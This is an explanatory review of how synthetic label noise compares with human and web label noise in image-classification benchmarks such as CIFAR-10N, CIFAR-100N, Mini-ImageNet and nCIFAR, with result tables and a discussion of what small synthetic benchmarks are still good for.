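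In the published counts, people tend to make the same mistakes. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all right on 59.79%, so they all gave the same wrong label on 0.48%, or about 240 images. If workers erred independently and chose evenly among the nine wrong classes, this would happen on three or four images. Some of the 240 original labels may themselves be wrong, since Northcutt and colleagues found errors in a similar share of the CIFAR-10 test labels.

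The workers' preferences partly support the usual CIFAR-10 class map. They labelled too many images "automobile" rather than "truck" and "horse" rather than "deer", the directions Patrini and colleagues assumed.

For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, first choosing one of 20 groups and then a class within it. About 40.2% of the class labels differ from the clean ones. Some of these differences are not really mistakes. For example, when a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the clean label is usually "flatfish", but workers often chose "man".

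### The same flip rates, a different ranking

Wei and colleagues divided the images of each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar pictures and found that the workers' flip rates differed clearly between groups. To see how this affects training, they drew synthetic labels from the transition matrix of the human labels. Each class loses the same share of labels to each other class as it does in the human labels, but the errors fall on random images within the class.

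They trained a ResNet-34 with each of several methods on both human and synthetic labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the worst label set of CIFAR-10N and for CIFAR-100N. The synthetic-label figures are the human-label accuracies plus the gaps reported in the paper.

| Method | CIFAR-10, synthetic | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-100, synthetic | CIFAR-100, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
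| DivideMix | 92.9 | 92.6 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
| Negative label smoothing | 87.0 | 83.0 | 59.9 | 58.6 |
| Forward correction | 86.9 | 79.8 | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| Cross-entropy (baseline) | 86.7 | 77.7 | 56.7 | 55.5 |
| Peer loss | 86.7 | 82.0 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
| F-divergence | 86.7 | 82.5 | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| Co-teaching+ | 85.9 | 83.3 | 57.3 | 57.9 |
| CAL | 85.8 | 85.4 | 62.2 | 61.7 |

On CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise, all the methods except DivideMix score within 1.2 points of one another, and none of them beats cross-entropy by more than 0.3 points. On human labels, the same methods span 7.7 points and cross-entropy comes last. CAL, which was designed for instance-dependent noise, moves from last place to second, so the synthetic results alone would have given an experimenter no reason to use it.

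Both versions have the same transition matrix, so each class has the same margin in both. They differ in which images are mislabeled. Human errors concentrate on certain kinds of images, and among those a wrong label can outnumber the correct one even if the class as a whole has a positive margin, as in the clustered noise of Drory and colleagues.

The ranking changed less on CIFAR-100. The same three methods lead in the same order on both versions, and no accuracy in the table changes by more than 1.3 points. DivideMix kept its large lead with human labels on both datasets. The order changed only among methods a point or less apart, and their original order may have been due to chance.

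Wei and colleagues also compared memorisation, counting a training image as memorised once the network gave some class a probability above 0.95. On CIFAR-10, networks memorised mislabelled images more readily when the errors were human. A person who labels an unclear cat as a dog has usually seen something doglike in it, so that label is easier for the network to fit.

These results are five years old and leave little room for progress on CIFAR-10N. With 40% of labels wrong, DivideMix was already within three points of its accuracy with clean labels. CIFAR-100N leaves more room, but recent gains there need checking against the old scores. Step-E, Du's 2025 method, reached 50.4%, while plain cross-entropy had reached 55.5% in 2021. Different networks and training schedules may explain the gap. Step-E may still help a stronger baseline, but the published gain doesn't show that it would.

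### Wrong pictures from image search

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built datasets in which the rate of real label errors could be set. They collected pictures from Google image search, using class names and existing training images as queries, and had three to five people judge whether each picture matched its label. This took about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 pictures. They then used pictures that had failed this check to replace between 0% and 80% of the training images in Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 varied classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car.

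This "web noise" replaces the image and keeps the label. Many of the wrong pictures belong to no class in the dataset. The class "ladybug", for example, includes pictures of flies and other insects. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues applied symmetric noise at the same ten rates, always drawing the new label from the other classes.

They trained networks from scratch with seven methods, tuning each one at every noise rate. Best accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten rates, was as follows for five of them:

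| Method | Mini-ImageNet, symmetric | Mini-ImageNet, web | Cars, symmetric | Cars, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 58.3 | 64.9 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| Dropout | 59.3 | 65.7 | 62.8 | 84.1 |
| Mixup | 60.7 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 82.5 |
| MentorNet | 61.8 | 65.1 | 56.8 | 78.9 |
| MentorMix | 70.9 | 67.0 | 67.7 | 83.6 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. MentorNet gives little or no weight to high-loss examples. MentorMix, the paper's own method, combines Mixup and MentorNet.

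On Mini-ImageNet, MentorMix beats standard training by 12.6 points under symmetric noise but only 2.1 under web noise. MentorNet ranks second of the seven methods under symmetric noise and fifth under web noise. On Cars with web noise, dropout, an older and more general technique, beats MentorMix by half a point, although the paper describes MentorMix as consistently outperforming the other methods. Dropout was trained for 100 more epochs than the rest, which may explain its lead. The paper's confidence intervals describe variation across the ten noise rates, not across seeds, so they can't show whether gaps this small are due to chance.

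Two findings from synthetic noise held under symmetric noise but weakened or disappeared under web noise:

- **Wrong labels do severe damage.** They did much less under web noise. Jiang and Yang (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, report that at a 60% noise rate on Cars, a network reached 66% accuracy with web noise and 9% with symmetric noise.
- **Accuracy peaks early and then falls.** Under web noise the fall was considerably smaller, and on Cars it was close to zero, so stopping early gained little.

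Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks may not learn the common patterns first under web noise, but the small fall in accuracy does not establish this. A network might learn those patterns first and then memorise the mislabelled images with little loss of accuracy, because learning to call a fly a "ladybug" causes no test errors if the test set contains no flies. Under symmetric noise, every mislabelled image belongs to a class in the test set.

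A third result did carry over. Among seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better after fine-tuning on noisy labels. With web noise, the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Cars.

Human errors on CIFAR-10 were thus harder than synthetic errors with the same transition matrix, while web errors were easier than synthetic errors matched only on noise rate. The two comparisons are therefore not equivalent, but "real-world noise" clearly covers very different problems, and success on one kind is weak evidence of success on another.

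### Detectors of wrong labels

Methods that look for mislabelled images give further evidence on the same question. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compares 25 of them. Each may flag as many training images as there are wrong labels, and the score is the percentage of wrong labels it misses:

| Detector | Pair flip, 20% | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 50% | CIFAR-10N aggregate, 9% | CIFAR-10N worst, 40% |
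|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-CPD | 5.3 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 14.7 |
| Mean-LM | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 23.9 | 13.1 |
| MeanProb-LM | 6.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 23.4 | 12.6 |
| Final loss | 13.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 33.9 | 15.8 |

The first three columns use synthetic noise on CIFAR-10. Mean-LM measures how far the network's score for the strongest other class exceeds its score for the given label, averaged over training. MeanProb-LM, which the benchmark introduces, averages the network's probabilities before comparing the classes. CTRL-CPD clusters images by how often the network's predictions differed from their labels in successive stages of training, then identifies wrong labels by a vote across the stages. The last row uses the loss at the end of training, similar to the criterion in Co-teaching.

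CTRL-CPD ranks first of the 25 on pair flip, fourth on the worst human labels and thirteenth on the aggregate ones. Mean-LM ranks first under symmetric noise and third on both human sets. In this case, symmetric noise was a better predictor of the result on human labels than pair flip, although pair flip is meant to imitate human confusion.

The aggregate set is probably closest to careful labelling in practice, and every detector missed at least 23% of the label errors in it, partly because a detector can flag only 9% of the images there. But even at a 40% noise rate, the best detector missed 12.6% of the human errors, compared with 5.6% of the errors at 50% symmetric noise.

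### The objection to balanced, closed datasets

In *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels*, Zhou, Ge and Wu (2021) argue that the usual corrupted CIFAR sets are unsuitable for evaluating methods. Every image in those sets belongs to one of the known classes, whereas more than half of the "jacket" images in Clothing1M show jeans, which are not among its 14 classes. Symmetric noise also leaves the correctly labelled images evenly divided between classes, whereas in collected data some classes usually have far fewer of them than others.

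Their alternative, nCIFAR, has separate settings for "open" noise, from outside images, and "closed" noise, from the known classes. In nCIFAR100-0.3-0.3, each label has 500 images: 150 from another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, and on average 150 from other CIFAR-100 classes and 200 that are correctly labeled. Similar classes supply more of the errors. Zhou and colleagues measure similarity with word vectors, which place words of related meaning close together, and weight each outside class by e^(similarity/0.1). A class with similarity 0.8 is about 20 times as likely to supply a given image as one with similarity 0.5. The number of correct labels varies between classes because some classes have more close matches than others.

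This adds two features that ordinary corruption lacks, but word vectors capture meaning rather than appearance. The mislabeled images within each class are also chosen at random, so nCIFAR does not reproduce how human errors cluster on confusing pictures.

They also object to using accuracy when the test classes differ in size. If 99% of test images belong to class A, a model that always answers "A" scores 99%. They recommend mean average precision (mAP), which ranks the test images for each class by the probability the model gives that class, highest first. At each image that belongs to the class, it computes the fraction of images ranked so far that also belong. The average of these fractions is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over classes. With two classes, the model that always answers "A" gets about 99% for A and 1% for the other class, so its mAP is about 50%.

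On Clothing1M, whose test set is unbalanced, which method does better depends on whether they are compared by accuracy or mAP. At the final epoch, an existing method called AugDesc had higher accuracy than the paper's own method, F&F (75.2% against 74.9%), but lower mAP (72.9% against 75.3%). AugDesc did better on common classes and worse on rare ones. The paper's claim that imbalance does not affect mAP is too strong, since a random ranking scores lower on a rare class. mAP is useful here because it counts every class equally, but averaging the accuracies of the classes would do that too, while still evaluating the model's top answers rather than its rankings.

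The objection to accuracy does not apply to full MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, whose test classes are equal or nearly equal in size. Zhou and colleagues themselves use accuracy on nCIFAR because its test sets are balanced.

Their results also do not show that the old datasets rank methods wrongly. F&F beats DivideMix on all five versions of nCIFAR and beats DivideMix's published scores on all four ordinary corrupted sets they tried. They conclude that closed noise is less harmful than open noise, but the evidence is weak. Over five runs, removing only the open noise from the second stage of training gave 69.9% accuracy (standard deviation 0.1 points), and removing only the closed noise gave 69.8% (standard deviation 0.3 points).

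The main advantage of simple corruption is that it changes only the labels. Realistic data can combine wrong labels with outside images and unequal classes, and a method may then score best by handling any one of the three. With nCIFAR, an experimenter can set the open noise to zero, but the class imbalance still grows with the closed noise. It makes sense to start with simple corruption and add one complication at a time.

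### From CIFAR-10 to MNIST

Findings can also fail to transfer between image sets even when the noise is the same. Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, looked for traces of label noise in networks' activations just before the output layer. They recorded these activations for 300 test images and treated each image as a point in space. They then connected all points closer than some distance and gradually increased that distance. As the distance grows, loops of connected points appear and later fill in. A loop's lifetime is the range of distances over which it exists.

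The first three rows below give the rank correlation between a measure and the noise rate. A value of −1 means the measure always falls as noise rises.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loops | −0.80 | +0.36 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Total lifetime, epoch 10 | −0.97 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| Total lifetime, epoch 50 | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.88 |
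| Epoch from which total lifetime stays higher with noisy labels than with clean ones | 30 | 30 | never |

Only the effect in the second row holds on all three sets, and it reverses on a collection of news texts, where the correlation is +0.87. An experimenter who had studied only CIFAR-10 might have reported all four rows as general effects of label noise. On the human labels of CIFAR-10N, the total lifetime correlates significantly with the noise rate only after the activations are rescaled to equal length.

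The network is another possible cause, because Sun and colleagues used an 18-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and small fully connected networks for the other two image sets. The network clearly matters, since a 34-layer version on CIFAR-10 showed no crossing. But the number of loops also had no significant correlation with noise on CIFAR-100, where they used the same 18-layer design. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST still differed in the last row, although they shared a type of network.

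### What small synthetic benchmarks are still good for

The first use is **checking code**. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues meant to mislabel the images a network was most uncertain about. Their program computed the uncertainty scores in shuffled order but assigned them to images in the original order, so the errors fell at random. They discovered this and relabelled the experiment accordingly. With clean labels, anyone can catch such a bug in seconds by comparing the average uncertainty of the flipped and unflipped images. Counting the flips is just as quick and gives the true noise rate. At a nominal 40%, their class map changed 20% of the labels and their draws from all ten classes changed 36%, as arithmetic predicts.

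Synthetic noise is also the best tool for testing why a method works. The clearest evidence that human errors differ from synthetic ones came from a synthetic control that kept the transition matrix but moved the errors to random images. Similarly, if a method is thought to work by recognising similar classes, researchers can compare its advantage under a class map that links similar classes with its advantage under one that links dissimilar classes at the same noise rate. If the advantage is equally large on both, the explanation is wrong, however accurate the method is.

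The third is **finding failures quickly**. If a method collapses on clean Fashion-MNIST, as trimmed cross-entropy did, or loses a whole class at 20% symmetric noise, its developer learns this in minutes instead of after days of training on a large dataset. However, scoring slightly below the baseline on a synthetic benchmark is a poor reason to abandon a method meant for human errors. CAL and Co-teaching+ scored about a point below the baseline on synthetic CIFAR-10 labels but six to eight points above it on human ones.
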